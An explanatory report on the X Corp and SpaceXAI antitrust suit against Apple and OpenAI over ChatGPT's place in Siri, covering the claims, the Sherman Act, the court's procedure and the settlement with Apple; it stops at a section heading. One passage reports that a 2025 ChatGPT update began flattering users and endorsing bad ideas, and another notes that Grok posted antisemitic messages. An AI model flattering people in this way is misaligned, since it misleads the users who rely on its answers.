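# X Corp and SpaceXAI's September 2026 dismissal of Apple from their antitrust suit against Apple and OpenAI

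## What happened in September 2026, and who is involved?

On 14 September 2026, two of Elon Musk's companies dropped their antitrust (competition law) claims against Apple. The companies are X Corp, which runs the social network X, and SpaceXAI, which makes the chatbot Grok. They had sued Apple and OpenAI together in August 2025, in the federal court in Fort Worth, Texas, because Apple had built OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, into the iPhone. They disclosed no terms and gave no reasons for dropping the claims. They kept their claims against OpenAI, which are due to go before a jury in March 2027.

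X Corp and SpaceXAI asked for a dismissal with prejudice, which bars them from bringing the same claims against Apple again. Apple did not oppose the request, and Judge Mark Pittman granted it the same day, as Katz reported in *Elon Musk’s X, SpaceXAI Resolve Apple Antitrust Claims* (2026). The two sides had reached a settlement, though Reuters could not yet confirm this in its story, which Claims Journal ran as *Musk’s X Corp and SpaceXAI Resolve Antitrust Lawsuit Against Apple* (2026). The day after the dismissal, OpenAI filed an emergency motion to see the settlement, according to Law360's *OpenAI Wants To See Details Of SpaceXAI's Deal With Apple*. The court later refused.

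### The companies and their names

Musk founded the AI company in 2023 under the name xAI. Fortune (2026) reported that its stated aim was an AI that would be "truth seeking" and have a "rebellious streak". Musk had already co-founded OpenAI and later clashed with it, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Merger Poses Bigger Threat to OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) recounts. OpenAI regards the Texas suit as further harassment by a founder who left. X Corp. and xAI's *Complaint* (2025) names Apple Inc. and three OpenAI entities (OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI, L.L.C. and OpenAI OpCo, LLC) as defendants, though readers can think of the three as one for most purposes.

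X Corp and xAI started as separate Musk businesses. On 28 March 2025 xAI's parent company bought X's parent company, and on 2 February 2026 SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company, bought xAI's parent and so acquired X as well. Both dates appear in Development Corporate's blog post *The Common Control Troika* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) cites unnamed people who said the February deal valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion. SpaceX then offered 555,555,555 shares to the public, according to its *Preliminary Prospectus* (2026), dated 3 June, and listed on Nasdaq on 12 June. So the two plaintiffs already had a common parent when they sued, and by the time they dropped Apple that parent belonged to a listed company with outside shareholders.

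The AI company's name has changed twice since the suit began. xAI's *Terms of Service* (2026), which took effect in April, still used the name X.AI LLC. On 6 July the company announced that it was now SpaceXAI, according to Engadget's *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (2026). Some outlets kept writing "xAI", as Constantin (2026) did on the day of the dismissal in *xAI dismisses its Apple claims, with no terms disclosed*.

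On 4 October, Musk agreed in a reply to a user on X to rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI. According to KSL's *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI*, he did so because of President Trump's push to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026), dated 27 October, give the legal name as SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC, a Nevada company with its main office in Austin, Texas. Reports from November 2026 that mention SpaceXSI are about the same company, the maker of Grok, that settled with Apple under the name SpaceXAI.

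### How ChatGPT works inside the iPhone

ChatGPT and Grok are competing chatbots. A person types or speaks a request in ordinary language, and a large language model (software trained on enormous quantities of text) produces a reply. Both are available on the web and as apps, and Grok is also built into X.

Siri, Apple's voice assistant, has been part of the iPhone since 2011, and for most of that time it has handled short commands such as setting a timer or calling a contact. Apple Intelligence is Apple's name for a wider set of AI features on its phones, tablets and computers, including a better Siri and tools that rewrite or summarise text. Apple announced it on 10 June 2024 and said the same day that ChatGPT would be available within it. The ChatGPT integration reached iPhone owners that December with the iOS 18.2 update.

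As Apple launched it, a request went through these steps:

1. The owner of a sufficiently recent iPhone turns on the ChatGPT option in the settings. There is no need for a ChatGPT account, and no charge.
2. The owner asks Siri something, say what to cook with two leeks and some stale bread. Siri deals with simple requests by itself.
3. If Apple's software rates the question as one that ChatGPT would handle better, a message on the screen asks whether to send it there. The same goes for a photograph or a document. An owner who already knows that they want ChatGPT can ask Siri for it by name.
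4. If the owner agrees, the phone sends the request to OpenAI's computers. Apple hides the phone's internet address, and OpenAI undertook not to store requests from people without an account. For people who have signed in to ChatGPT, OpenAI's usual data policies apply.
5. The reply comes back in Siri's own window. The owner never opens the ChatGPT app and need not have it.

ChatGPT is also available in Apple's writing tools, where it can draft text from a description, and in the feature that answers questions about what the camera is pointed at.

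Somebody who prefers Grok has to download an app from Apple's App Store, open it, and ask the question there. This takes a few seconds more, and much of the lawsuit is about how much that extra effort matters. X Corp and SpaceXAI say the arrangement shut rival chatbots out. Constantin notes that Apple and OpenAI say it was never exclusive.

### The law behind the claims

The suit is based mainly on the Sherman Act, the US antitrust law of 1890. Government agencies enforce the act, but a company whose business is harmed by a violation can also sue, as X Corp and xAI did.

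Section 1 of the Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If the only two bakeries in a town agree on the price of a loaf, they break Section 1. A baker who matches the other's price without an agreement does not. The word "unreasonably" matters because almost every contract restrains somebody. A café that signs up with one coffee roaster, for example, turns the others away. Courts condemn a few kinds of agreement outright, especially price-fixing between competitors. For most others, including most deals between a supplier and a distributor, they weigh the harm to competition against the benefits. A Section 1 claim requires an agreement between at least two parties, but the plaintiff doesn't have to sue all of them.

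Section 2 deals with monopoly, and a single firm can violate it alone. Being big is legal, and so is becoming a monopolist by selling a better product. It is illegal to get or keep a monopoly by shutting competitors out. For example, a town's only taxi firm may hold that position because its service is good, but it may not protect it by paying the only local garage to turn away rivals' cars. Section 2 also covers attempts to monopolise, where the plaintiff must prove both an intent to monopolise and a dangerous probability of success, and conspiracies to monopolise, which require more than one participant.

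Deciding whether a firm has a monopoly requires first defining the relevant market, which is the set of products that buyers treat as substitutes. A café that sells all the coffee beyond an airport's security gates has a tiny share of the city's coffee trade, but it may be the whole market for passengers waiting to board. Economists often test a proposed market by imagining that one seller controls every product in it and asking whether that seller could profitably raise prices by about five per cent. If too many buyers would switch to another product, the market is too narrow and should include that product. The test is hard to apply to chatbots, which many people use for free, because a five per cent increase on a price of zero is still zero. One alternative is to ask whether the seller could profitably lower quality.

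Monopoly power is the ability to raise prices or exclude competitors within the relevant market. Plaintiffs seldom have direct proof of it, such as a price rise that lost a firm few customers, so they usually begin with market share. US courts rarely find monopoly power in a firm with less than half of a market, and some have required well over half. X Corp and xAI alleged that Apple had 65 per cent of US smartphones and OpenAI 80 per cent of generative AI chatbots, as JURIST's *X targets Apple and OpenAI in antitrust lawsuit* reported. Both figures depend on which products count as part of the market. If people also treat search engines as a substitute for chatbots, for instance, OpenAI's share would be much smaller.

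Foreclosure means shutting rivals out of customers or distribution they need to compete. If a brewer pays every pub in a city to pour only its beer, a new brewer has no pubs to sell to. Courts look at how much of the market the deal closes off, for how long, and whether rivals can reach customers another way, as the new brewer might through supermarkets. Grok has been available in the iPhone's App Store all along, so the plaintiffs need to show that an ordinary app can't make up for not having a place inside Siri.

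### How a civil case moves through a US court

X Corp. and xAI began the case on 25 August 2025 by filing a complaint, the document in which a plaintiff alleges what happened and which laws the defendant broke, and asks the court for a remedy. In the 61-page complaint, the companies call the affair "a tale of two monopolists joining forces" and demand a jury trial. A complaint contains only allegations, which are untested when it is filed.

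The defendant can answer with a motion to dismiss. The judge then assumes that the alleged facts are true and asks only whether they would plausibly entitle the plaintiff to a remedy. Denying the motion lets the case continue but does not establish that the allegations are true. Apple and OpenAI each filed such a motion, and Judge Pittman denied both on 13 November 2025 without explaining the decision in the written order, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Apple Lose Bid to Toss Musk xAI Suit Over Competition* (2025). iClarified's *Judge Allows Elon Musk's Antitrust Lawsuit Against Apple and OpenAI to Proceed* (2025) quotes the judge's remark that summary judgment would suit the issues better.

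The next stage is discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant documents and testimony. It is usually slow and expensive, and it gives competitors a view of each other's private business that they would not otherwise get. Courts issue protective orders to limit who may read what. When one side thinks the other is holding back, it files a motion to compel. X Corp and xAI filed one on 5 January 2026, OpenAI objected on 16 January, and a hearing followed on 21 January, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of Texas's *Order* (2026). On 2 February, OpenAI (2026) filed its own motion to compel against the plaintiffs.

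After both sides have gathered evidence, either can ask for summary judgment, a ruling without trial. The judge grants it if no material fact is genuinely in dispute and the law favours the side that asked. This is a much harder test for a plaintiff than the motion to dismiss, because the plaintiff can no longer rely on allegations and needs evidence that a reasonable jury could accept. Many antitrust cases end at this stage, often over the definition of the market.

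Claims that survive go to trial. The jury decides the disputed facts, and the plaintiff has to show that its version is more likely true than not, a lower standard than the proof beyond reasonable doubt required in a criminal case. The jury also sets any damages, while the judge decides whether to order a business to change its conduct. Most civil cases never reach trial, because the parties can settle at any stage. If there are several defendants, one can settle and the case can continue against the rest. Apple left this case about six months before the trial date.

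### Timeline

- **10 June 2024:** Apple announces the ChatGPT integration.
- **28 March 2025:** xAI's parent company buys the parent company of X.
- **25 August 2025:** X Corp and xAI sue Apple and OpenAI in Fort Worth.
- **16 October 2025:** Judge Pittman keeps the case in Texas, according to Law360's *X Corp. et al v. Apple Inc. et al*.
- **13 November 2025:** Judge Pittman denies both motions to dismiss.
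- **2 February 2026:** SpaceX acquires xAI, and X with it.
- **6 July 2026:** xAI takes the name SpaceXAI.
- **14 September 2026:** X Corp and SpaceXAI drop their claims against Apple with prejudice.
- **Later in September 2026:** The court rules that OpenAI may not see the settlement, as Law360's *OpenAI Can't See SpaceXAI, Apple Antitrust Settlement Terms* reports.
- **March 2027:** Date set for the jury trial against OpenAI.

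## What did the suit accuse Apple of, and how did Apple answer?

X Corp and xAI accused Apple of making ChatGPT the only chatbot built into the iPhone. They said Apple was protecting a smartphone monopoly by holding back apps that would make it easier to switch phones. They also said Apple was using the App Store against them by ranking Grok and X low, leaving both off its lists of recommended apps, and taking too long to approve their updates.

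Apple moved to dismiss the suit on 30 September 2025 and filed a second brief on 4 November. It mainly argued that the alleged conduct would not be illegal even if the allegations were true. MacRumors' *Apple Files Motion to Dismiss xAI Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Deal* (2025) quotes Apple as calling the rest of the case "speculation on top of speculation".

### ChatGPT as the only built-in chatbot

Nobody disputed that in August 2025 ChatGPT was the only chatbot that worked through Siri. X Corp and xAI said this hurt Grok in two ways. First, iPhone owners who can already put questions to a chatbot through Siri have less reason to download another, according to the summary of the argument in heise online's *Competition at the top of the charts*. Second, chatbot companies learn from what people ask, and BGR's *Judge Rules xAI's Lawsuit Against Apple Can Continue* reports X Corp and xAI's complaint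 that only ChatGPT received "billions of user prompts originating from hundreds of millions of iPhones".

The data argument is probably weaker than it sounds. OpenAI can't train a model on requests it has promised not to store, so the size of its advantage depends on how many iPhone owners sign in to ChatGPT. Outsiders couldn't have known that number when the suit began.

Apple mainly argued that its contract with OpenAI left it free to work with other chatbots. Its lawyers called the agreement "expressly not exclusive" and said everyone knew Apple intended to add more partners, according to MLex's *Apple moves to dismiss X Corp.'s US antitrust claims over OpenAI agreement* (2025). There was decent public evidence of that intention. On the day Apple announced the integration in June 2024, its head of software, Craig Federighi, said Google's chatbot, Gemini, might follow. In 2025 Google's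 chief executive, Sundar Pichai, spoke publicly about talks with Apple on adding Gemini, as MacRumors notes.

X Corp and xAI opposed the motion in October, telling the court that Apple and OpenAI were trying to preserve their monopolies (Perlman, 2025, *X Defends Antitrust Case Over Apple's Deal With OpenAI*). As evidence that the deal was exclusive, they pointed out that Siri still offered no second chatbot more than a year after the announcement, and they said Apple had turned many down. They also argued that the contract's wording was "legally irrelevant", a phrase OpenAI quoted in its reply, according to MLex's *OpenAI files reply in support of dismissing X Corp. US antitrust claims* (2025). Apple replied that the plaintiffs had misunderstood exclusive dealing and could not name a single court that had accepted their theory, according to the summary of its brief in MLex's *Apple files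 reply supporting dismissal of X Corp. US antitrust claims* (2025).

Both sides had a point about the law. In *Tampa Electric v. Nashville Coal* (1961), the Supreme Court said that a contract can count as exclusive if its practical effect is to stop the buyer from using a competitor's goods, even if the contract doesn't include a promise not to use them. But something in the arrangement has to produce that effect.

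A cinema that sells only one brand of cola plainly has an exclusive deal if its contract with the supplier bans other brands. A court may well also treat the deal as exclusive if the contract allows other brands but cancels a large discount as soon as the cinema stocks one, because losing the discount works much like a ban. If the cinema could stock other brands without penalty and just hasn't, it has a single supplier but no exclusive deal.

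Apple said, in effect, that it faced no penalty for adding another chatbot. To defeat that defence, X Corp and xAI needed to find something that deterred Apple from adding Grok, such as a payment or a promise outside the written contract. The contract was not public when they sued, so they had to infer its effect from Apple's behaviour, which was consistent both with an exclusive deal and with a company being slow and careful with its first outside chatbot.

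Apple also argued that it had no legal obligation to work with everybody. Its lawyers said X Corp was demanding that Apple partner with every chatbot company at the same time, "regardless of quality, privacy or safety considerations". Lovejoy's *Apple asks judge to dismiss absurd AI claim by Elon Musk*, which quotes the motion at length, calls X Corp's claim patently absurd.

Apple's argument is sound as a statement of the law. Even monopolists can generally choose whom they do business with in the US. The Supreme Court confirmed this in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004) and left only a narrow exception. The best-known example is *Aspen Skiing* (1985), in which the owner of three of Aspen's four ski mountains ended a joint lift ticket that it had sold for years with the owner of the fourth. Apple had never had Grok in Siri, so it had no earlier arrangement to end. If X Corp and xAI had sued only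 because Apple refused to add Grok to Siri, they would almost certainly have lost.

But they sued over Apple's agreement with OpenAI, and the law treats an agreement differently from a refusal to deal. Apple can decide by itself that Grok isn't good enough for Siri, but if it promises OpenAI that it will keep Grok out, Section 1 applies to that promise. So Apple is a bit unfair when it describes the claim as a demand for universal partnership. That description is a good answer to a claim about refusing to deal, but it doesn't help much if Apple promised to keep other chatbots out. The dispute over the ChatGPT integration therefore depends largely on whether Apple made such a promise, in writing or otherwise.

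BGR calls xAI's argument "somewhat flimsy" because iPhone owners can get Grok anyway, through its app or a browser.

Apple has a strong practical point that the App Store is open to Grok, but this isn't a complete legal defence. X Corp and xAI relied on *United States v. Microsoft*, as JURIST reported. In 2001, a federal appeals court ruled in that case that Microsoft had illegally protected its monopoly in PC operating systems, partly through deals with internet access providers. The providers agreed to promote Microsoft's web browser and to limit how they distributed Netscape's, the main competitor. Although anybody could still download Netscape's browser, the court found the deals illegal because they closed off one of the two cheapest and most effective ways of getting a browser to users (the other was preinstalling it on new PCs). By the same reasoning, a place inside Siri could matter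 even though the App Store is open to Grok.

The strength of the comparison with Microsoft depends on how much worse off a rival is when users have to download its product. In the late 1990s, downloading a browser over a telephone line was slow and often failed, whereas Grok takes perhaps a minute to install. Microsoft's contracts also contained explicit restrictions, while Apple said its own contract had none. In January 2025, the month after the ChatGPT integration reached iPhones, the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek rose from obscurity to the top of Apple's US download chart. That suggests a chatbot can find customers without being built into Siri, though Grok might still have found more if it had been.

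### The smartphone monopoly and super apps

Second, X Corp and xAI alleged that Apple fears losing its share of the US smartphone market, which they put at 65 per cent, to generative AI. TechRepublic's *Musk’s X and xAI Sue Apple and OpenAI, Alleging They Suppressed Grok* quotes their claim that Apple recognises the threat from companies like theirs because the technology may "upend the smartphone market".

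The plaintiffs were particularly concerned with super apps. A super app combines many services, so that a person can message friends, pay bills, order a taxi and book a doctor without leaving it. Outside companies usually supply some of these services as small programs that run inside the main app. WeChat in China is the standard example. Musk has said since 2022 that he wants to turn X into an "everything app" of this kind. 9to5Mac counted nearly 80 mentions of super apps in the complaint, though most people took the lawsuit to be about chatbots.

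The theory connects super apps and chatbots to the price of an iPhone:

1. Apple has most of the US smartphone market and makes a lot of money from people who buy one iPhone after another.
2. Many of these people stay partly because leaving is a nuisance. They would have to replace apps, move their messages and photographs, and get used to a different system.
3. A super app works in much the same way on an iPhone and on a phone that runs Android, Google's operating system. Somebody who does most things inside one can change phones, sign in again and carry on.
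4. A good chatbot could have a similar effect. The hard computing happens in a data centre, so a cheap phone can give the same answers as an expensive one. If people come to do their shopping and planning by asking a chatbot, they will care less about which phone they ask it on.
5. As leaving gets easier, Apple has to cut its prices or improve its phones faster to keep its customers.
6. To avoid this, Apple holds back the apps that threaten it. It gives ChatGPT the only place inside Siri, and it ranks competing chatbots and super apps low in the App Store and delays their updates.
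7. The apps grow more slowly than they would have, people keep buying iPhones, and Apple keeps its share and its prices.

This theory is close to the one that succeeded against Microsoft. Netscape's browser did not compete with Windows, but programs written to run in a browser could one day have worked on any computer, which would have made it less important whether a PC ran Windows. The court accepted that Microsoft could break the law by crushing a product that was only a potential threat to its monopoly. The US government made a similar argument about super apps when it sued Apple in 2024. Some people at Apple took the danger seriously. In May 2025 Eddy Cue, who runs Apple's services business, testified in the government's case against Google that people might not need an iPhone in ten years.

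Still, the accusation fails if any step is wrong, and several look doubtful. Apple's phrase "speculation on top of speculation" describes this accusation better than it does the other two.

The market share is one problem. Microsoft had more than 95 per cent of its market, so the court had no trouble calling it a monopolist. A share of 65 per cent leaves room for argument, especially when the competitors include Samsung and Google, which can both afford to undercut Apple. The figure also applies only to the United States. Apple sells roughly one in five of the world's smartphones, and if a court defined the market as worldwide, the claim of monopoly would collapse. (Courts usually accept a national market when buyers can't easily shop abroad, and an American who wants a phone that works with an American network mostly buys it at home.)

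The ChatGPT deal also fits poorly with the theory that Apple was so afraid of chatbots. ChatGPT is the most popular chatbot in the country, and it runs on Android too. If chatbots weaken people's attachment to the iPhone, ChatGPT should weaken it more than Grok does, yet Apple introduced ChatGPT to its own customers. The theory could still be right if Apple expected to keep control by having ChatGPT answer through Siri, so that people would credit the phone with the answer. Apple may also have thought one chatbot partner would be easier to handle than several competitors. But a simpler explanation is that Siri was behind, customers wanted a chatbot, and OpenAI had the best-known one.

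9to5Mac also notes that other companies built super apps under broadly the same App Store rules that Musk blames for X's failure to become one. The plaintiffs had prepared two letters asking for documents from such companies, and the complaint mentions several others, including Grab in Singapore, Gojek in Indonesia, Tata Neu in India, ZaloPay in Vietnam and Rakuten in Japan. 9to5Mac concludes that Musk was using the courts to find somebody else to blame.

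That goes a little too far. In China, India, Indonesia and Vietnam, far more people have Android phones than iPhones, so a super app could become huge there without much help from Apple, which it could not do in the United States. Japan is a better comparison because iPhones are about as common there as in the United States, and Rakuten still managed to build a large group of linked services. The United States also lacks a super app for many other reasons. Americans already had credit cards and separate apps that worked well, and many would hesitate to trust one company with their messages and their money. X Corp and xAI would have had to show that Apple's conduct made a real difference beyond these factors.

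There is also a legal obstacle. Courts normally let a company sue over a monopoly if it is a customer or a competitor in the monopolised market, and X Corp and xAI were neither in smartphones. An exception covers plaintiffs whose injury was the means by which the monopolist harmed the market. The two companies could try to use it by arguing that Apple held Grok and X back to protect the iPhone, but that argument works only if most of the chain above is true.

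### The App Store dispute

The third accusation became public first, two weeks before the suit. On the night of 11 August 2025, Musk asked on X why Apple refused to put X or Grok in the App Store's "Must Have" section. He wrote that X was the number one news app in the world and Grok was number five among all apps. Fortune (2025) reported that he then accused Apple of making it impossible for any AI company except OpenAI to reach number one. He called this "an unequivocal antitrust violation" and promised immediate legal action. According to 9to5Mac's *Apple and OpenAI fail to dismiss Elon Musk’s antitrust lawsuit*, xAI had just added features to the Grok app, and Musk was frustrated that it had not risen further in the rankings.

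Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it "a remarkable claim", given what he had heard about Musk manipulating X to help his own companies and hurt his competitors. This counter-accusation has no bearing on whether Apple had rigged anything. On the evening of 12 August, Apple said the App Store was "designed to be fair and free of bias" and featured thousands of apps through charts, automated recommendations and lists that experts selected "using objective criteria", according to a statement quoted in Axios' *Musk-Altman rivalry devolves into lawsuit threats, insults in social media brawl* (2025). In a further line reported by 9to5Mac, Apple said its goal was safe discovery for users and valuable opportunities for developers.

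Musk's posts conflated the charts with the "Must Have" section, which work differently. The charts rank apps by a formula that Apple doesn't publish, though recent downloads clearly count for a great deal. The "Must Have" section lists recommendations chosen by Apple's staff. In the complaint, X Corp and xAI added an accusation about app review, Apple's check of every new app and update before people can download it.

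*Elon Musk Threatens to Sue Apple Over AI Chatbots' App Store Rankings* (Jackson, 2025) reported that ChatGPT was number one among free iPhone apps the day after Musk's post. But Musk had said that no other AI company could reach that spot, and X users quickly pointed out that DeepSeek had held it earlier in the year (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Grok's automated answer to a question about the argument, which Lovejoy reproduces, also supported Altman, citing DeepSeek and the AI search app Perplexity. The answer was embarrassing for Musk, but a chatbot's answer isn't evidence, and Perplexity is a poor example because it topped the chart in India, while the suit is about the American market.

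In September 2025 Google's Gemini app replaced ChatGPT at the top of Apple's app chart, thanks to a popular image tool called Nano Banana, heise online reported. The suit was a few weeks old by then and Apple had good reason to be careful with its charts, so Gemini's rise is weaker evidence of Apple's earlier behavior than DeepSeek's, which came before the suit. Together, the two apps' rises show that what Musk had posted was false.

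In court, however, X Corp and xAI made a narrower claim. They said Apple was "deprioritizing" the apps of competing chatbots and super apps, which Apple could do without making it impossible for them to reach first place. Musk's own figures don't support even this claim, because fifth out of nearly two million apps is a high rank. Grok might have been second or third under a fair formula, but to prove that, the plaintiffs would need to see the formula and the download figures and then work out where Grok would otherwise have ranked.

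On the App Store's lists, at least, Musk's side had the basic fact right. When X Corp and xAI sued, TechRepublic found ChatGPT under "Popular Apps", but neither X nor Grok there or in the other section it checked. ChatGPT was only fourth on the store's list of top apps that day. The plaintiffs tied this to Apple's deal with OpenAI, arguing that without the "exclusive" arrangement, Apple would have no reason not to feature their apps more prominently (Dawn, *Apple, OpenAI ask US judge to dismiss Musk’s suit over AI competition*, 2025).

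Apple might well have left Grok out even without a deal with OpenAI, since it was recommending apps to everyone with an iPhone, including children. In July 2025, a month before Musk's post, Grok had produced a string of antisemitic messages on X, for which xAI apologised. X would also have been an awkward choice because it carries pornography. Apple said its experts used objective criteria, but it has never published them, so nobody outside the company can check whether it applied the same standard to ChatGPT.

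X Corp and xAI also complained that Apple took too long to review new versions of Grok. Such delays can be damaging because chatbot companies release new features every few weeks, and a feature stuck in review while a competitor launches something similar loses most of its publicity. Apple's statement of 12 August doesn't address this allegation, since it came before the complaint and was about how Apple features apps.

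This is also the easiest part of the App Store dispute to settle with evidence, because Apple knows when each update arrived and when it was approved. The accusation would be supported if Grok's updates regularly waited for days while ChatGPT's took hours and nothing about their content explained the difference, and refuted if the waits were similar. The plaintiffs made all of these complaints partly to support a claim under Texas competition law, so they specified that Apple and OpenAI had "caused fewer Texas iPhone users to download" the plaintiffs' apps.

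### Which accusations did legal commentators take seriously?

Law professors who commented on the case in August 2025 were mostly interested in the ChatGPT deal. The Decoder reported that Christine Bartholomew of the University at Buffalo called the suit a "canary in the coal mine" for later antitrust fights over AI. According to The Decoder, much would depend on whether the court accepted AI services as a distinct market. The Decoder treated the deal as a real legal question but did not predict that Musk's companies would win.

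Herbert Hovenkamp of the University of Pennsylvania, who co-wrote the leading US treatise on antitrust law, suggested that Apple might cite security and operational reasons in its defense. When a court weighs an agreement's harms against its benefits under Section 1, the plaintiff must first show harm. The defendant can then offer a legitimate reason for the agreement, and the plaintiff can try to show that a less restrictive arrangement would have worked as well. Apple could say that it has to vet any company that will receive its customers' questions and photographs, and that starting with one was sensible. X Corp and xAI could reply that Apple might have published its requirements and let in any chatbot that met them. Apple's reason sounds convincing for the first few months after launch, but less so the longer ChatGPT remains the only chatbot Apple has let in.

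Sarah Kreps, a professor at Cornell University who studies technology policy, was more doubtful about the case. She told TechTarget that monopoly cases are complex to prove. According to Fast Company (2025), she said xAI had to show that the partnership had "meaningfully raised prices for consumers, reduced innovation, or blocked consumer choice". Higher prices are hard to find because ChatGPT is free in Siri. Slower innovation is also hard to find in a year when several companies, including xAI, released much better chatbots. The plaintiffs had some evidence of blocked choice, because iPhone owners who wanted an outside chatbot in Siri could only use ChatGPT.

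Fast Company also suggested that the court might question xAI's right to sue because it competes directly with OpenAI. That worry seems overdone for the ChatGPT deal, since courts often hear exclusive-dealing cases from competitors who say a deal shut them out. But as JURIST pointed out, xAI would have to trace its losses to reduced competition rather than ordinary rivalry. If people preferred ChatGPT because it was better or because they had heard of it first, xAI has no antitrust remedy for the resulting losses.

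The harshest criticism in the press came from the trade site BGR, whose *Here's Why Elon Musk's Antitrust Case Against Apple Is Going To Fail* found the complaint "impressively written, but not legally persuasive". It considered the accusations about both Siri and the App Store weak, and attributed the suit largely to Musk's personal grievances against OpenAI. Grievance is a poor reason to dismiss a claim, since many good antitrust cases began with an angry competitor. But BGR was right that the public evidence against Apple was thin. Apart from ChatGPT's place in Siri and the missing recommendations, nearly all the evidence X Corp and xAI needed was in Apple's own files, which they could obtain only if the judge let the case proceed, as he did that November.

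## What does the suit accuse OpenAI of, and how does OpenAI answer?

The remaining claims all concern OpenAI's part in the ChatGPT deal. The table groups the original claims by the law they were brought under and marks those that ended with the dismissal.

| What the plaintiffs allege | Law | Market | Named | Since 14 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ChatGPT deal unreasonably restrained trade | Sherman Act, Section 1 | Smartphones and chatbots | Apple and OpenAI | Ended against Apple, continues against OpenAI |
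| Apple monopolised smartphones or tried to | Sherman Act, Section 2 | Smartphones | Apple | Ended |
| OpenAI monopolised chatbots or tried to | Sherman Act, Section 2 | Chatbots | OpenAI | Continues |
| Apple and OpenAI conspired to monopolise | Sherman Act, Section 2 | Smartphones and chatbots | Apple and OpenAI | Ended against Apple, continues against OpenAI |
| The same conduct harmed competition in Texas | Texas competition law | Smartphones and chatbots | Apple and OpenAI | Ended against Apple, continues against OpenAI |

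Texas courts interpret the state's competition law in line with the Sherman Act, so the Texas claims will probably succeed or fail with the federal ones.

### Why the plaintiffs care about iPhone prompts

The case against OpenAI is about the contract that put ChatGPT into Siri and the prompts (the requests people type or speak to a chatbot) that OpenAI receives as a result. OpenAI doesn't run the App Store, so it couldn't have ranked Grok too low or delayed its updates.

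X Corp and xAI argued that a chatbot's popularity helps it become more popular. Its maker learns from users' prompts what people want and where the answers go wrong, and uses some of the prompts to train the next version. The chatbot improves and attracts more users, who bring in more prompts and more money for computing. According to the complaint, ChatGPT already had 80 per cent of the chatbot market, and Apple then gave it prompts that no competitor could get. The companies argued that this would slow Grok's improvement, however good its engineers were.

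In August 2024 a federal judge in Washington, Amit Mehta, accepted a similar argument about search engines. He ruled that Google had illegally kept a monopoly in search, partly by paying Apple and others to make Google the default. He found that Google received nine times as many queries a day as all its competitors combined, and that this made its results better. In an analysis submitted as evidence, 93 per cent of 3.7 million different queries sent to Google or Microsoft's Bing went only to Google. A search engine that has never received a query has no record of which links people found useful for it, so Google's advantage is greatest with unusual queries.

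But X Corp and xAI have to show that chatbots work in the same way, and that the iPhone supplies enough prompts to matter.

### How much of ChatGPT's use comes through Siri?

Apple and OpenAI had published no count when the suit began, but other public figures give a rough idea. Apple said in June 2024 that people made 1.5 billion Siri requests a day. That figure covers all Apple devices and includes requests to set timers and make phone calls. The ChatGPT option works only on recent hardware, which among iPhones means the iPhone 15 Pro and later.

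If one Siri request in a hundred went to ChatGPT, that would be 15 million a day, or about 5.5 billion a year, so the complaint would be right to speak of "billions of user prompts". But OpenAI said in July 2025 that ChatGPT was receiving more than 2.5 billion prompts a day, so Siri would account for only about 0.6 per cent of them. Even if the rate were one in ten, which seems far too high, Siri's share would be 6 per cent.

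The one-in-a-hundred figure is a guess, and Apple and OpenAI have the real one, but it would have to be surprisingly large for these prompts to give OpenAI a decisive advantage. OpenAI also can't learn from all of them, given its promise about people without accounts. And a quick question to Siri is probably less useful for training than a long conversation in which the user keeps correcting the chatbot.

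The plaintiffs could make a better argument about customers. Someone who first uses ChatGPT through Siri may later download the app, open an account and pay for it. ChatGPT had about 300 million weekly users in December 2024, when the integration reached iPhones, and about 700 million in August 2025. X Corp and SpaceXAI can point to that growth, but it was worldwide, and much of it followed the March 2025 release of a very popular image generator. OpenAI's sign-up records should show how many new customers came from Siri.

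OpenAI has itself treated being built into a phone as valuable. In April 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, testified in the government's search case that OpenAI had tried and failed to get a similar deal with Samsung, which Google was paying to install Gemini. That makes it hard for OpenAI to argue that being built into Apple's phones hardly matters. But wanting such a deal is legal, and Turley's testimony doesn't show that the Apple deal kept anyone else out.

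### Do more prompts make a chatbot better?

Users' prompts can help a company improve its models. In 2022, OpenAI researchers took prompts that customers had sent to an earlier model, had people write or rank answers to them, and trained new models on the results. People preferred one new model's answers to those of an ordinary model more than a hundred times its size. But the researchers needed only tens of thousands of prompts, which a company with a small fraction of ChatGPT's users gets in a day.

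Having more user feedback than its competitors helps a company only if it knows how to use it, because feedback can also make a model worse. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update trained partly on whether users clicked thumbs up or thumbs down. ChatGPT began to flatter people and agree with bad ideas, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

The best evidence against the plaintiffs' theory comes from Grok. In February 2025, when the Grok app was only weeks old, Grok 3 topped a well-known leaderboard on which people compare two chatbots' answers without knowing which is which. In July 2025 xAI announced Grok 4 as "the most intelligent model in the world", and the next month it sued, saying that the lack of iPhone prompts was holding Grok back. A jury may excuse the announcement as ordinary marketing exaggeration, but xAI did produce a competitive model with only a small share of users.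 It did this mainly with a huge data centre in Memphis, and it could also train Grok on posts from X, which OpenAI couldn't freely use.

DeepSeek is another awkward example for the plaintiffs, because it had few users outside China before its sudden rise.

X Corp and SpaceXAI can reply that the harm builds up over time. A company might catch up once by spending heavily on computing, then gradually fall behind because it knows less about how people use chatbots. That could well be true of everyday matters, such as knowing when a person wants a short answer. But the plaintiffs need evidence that Grok is worse in some identifiable way because it lacks these prompts.

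In its motion of 2 February 2026, OpenAI told the court that xAI had produced no internal documents on the barriers that supposedly keep competitors out, or on how the ChatGPT integration deprives Grok of training data. Discovery was still under way, so this doesn't prove that no such documents exist.

OpenAI also accused xAI of destroying evidence. It filed a sworn statement from xAI's former finance chief, who said senior staff did business almost entirely over messaging apps set to delete messages automatically. He said he and Musk had discussed Grok's performance against its competitors on these apps, and that Musk set the messages to disappear within a week. He had worked at xAI for only about four months and had since joined OpenAI, which is a good reason for caution about his account. But if he is right, some of the most useful evidence about why Grok trailed ChatGPT no longer exists.

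### Are chatbots a market of their own?

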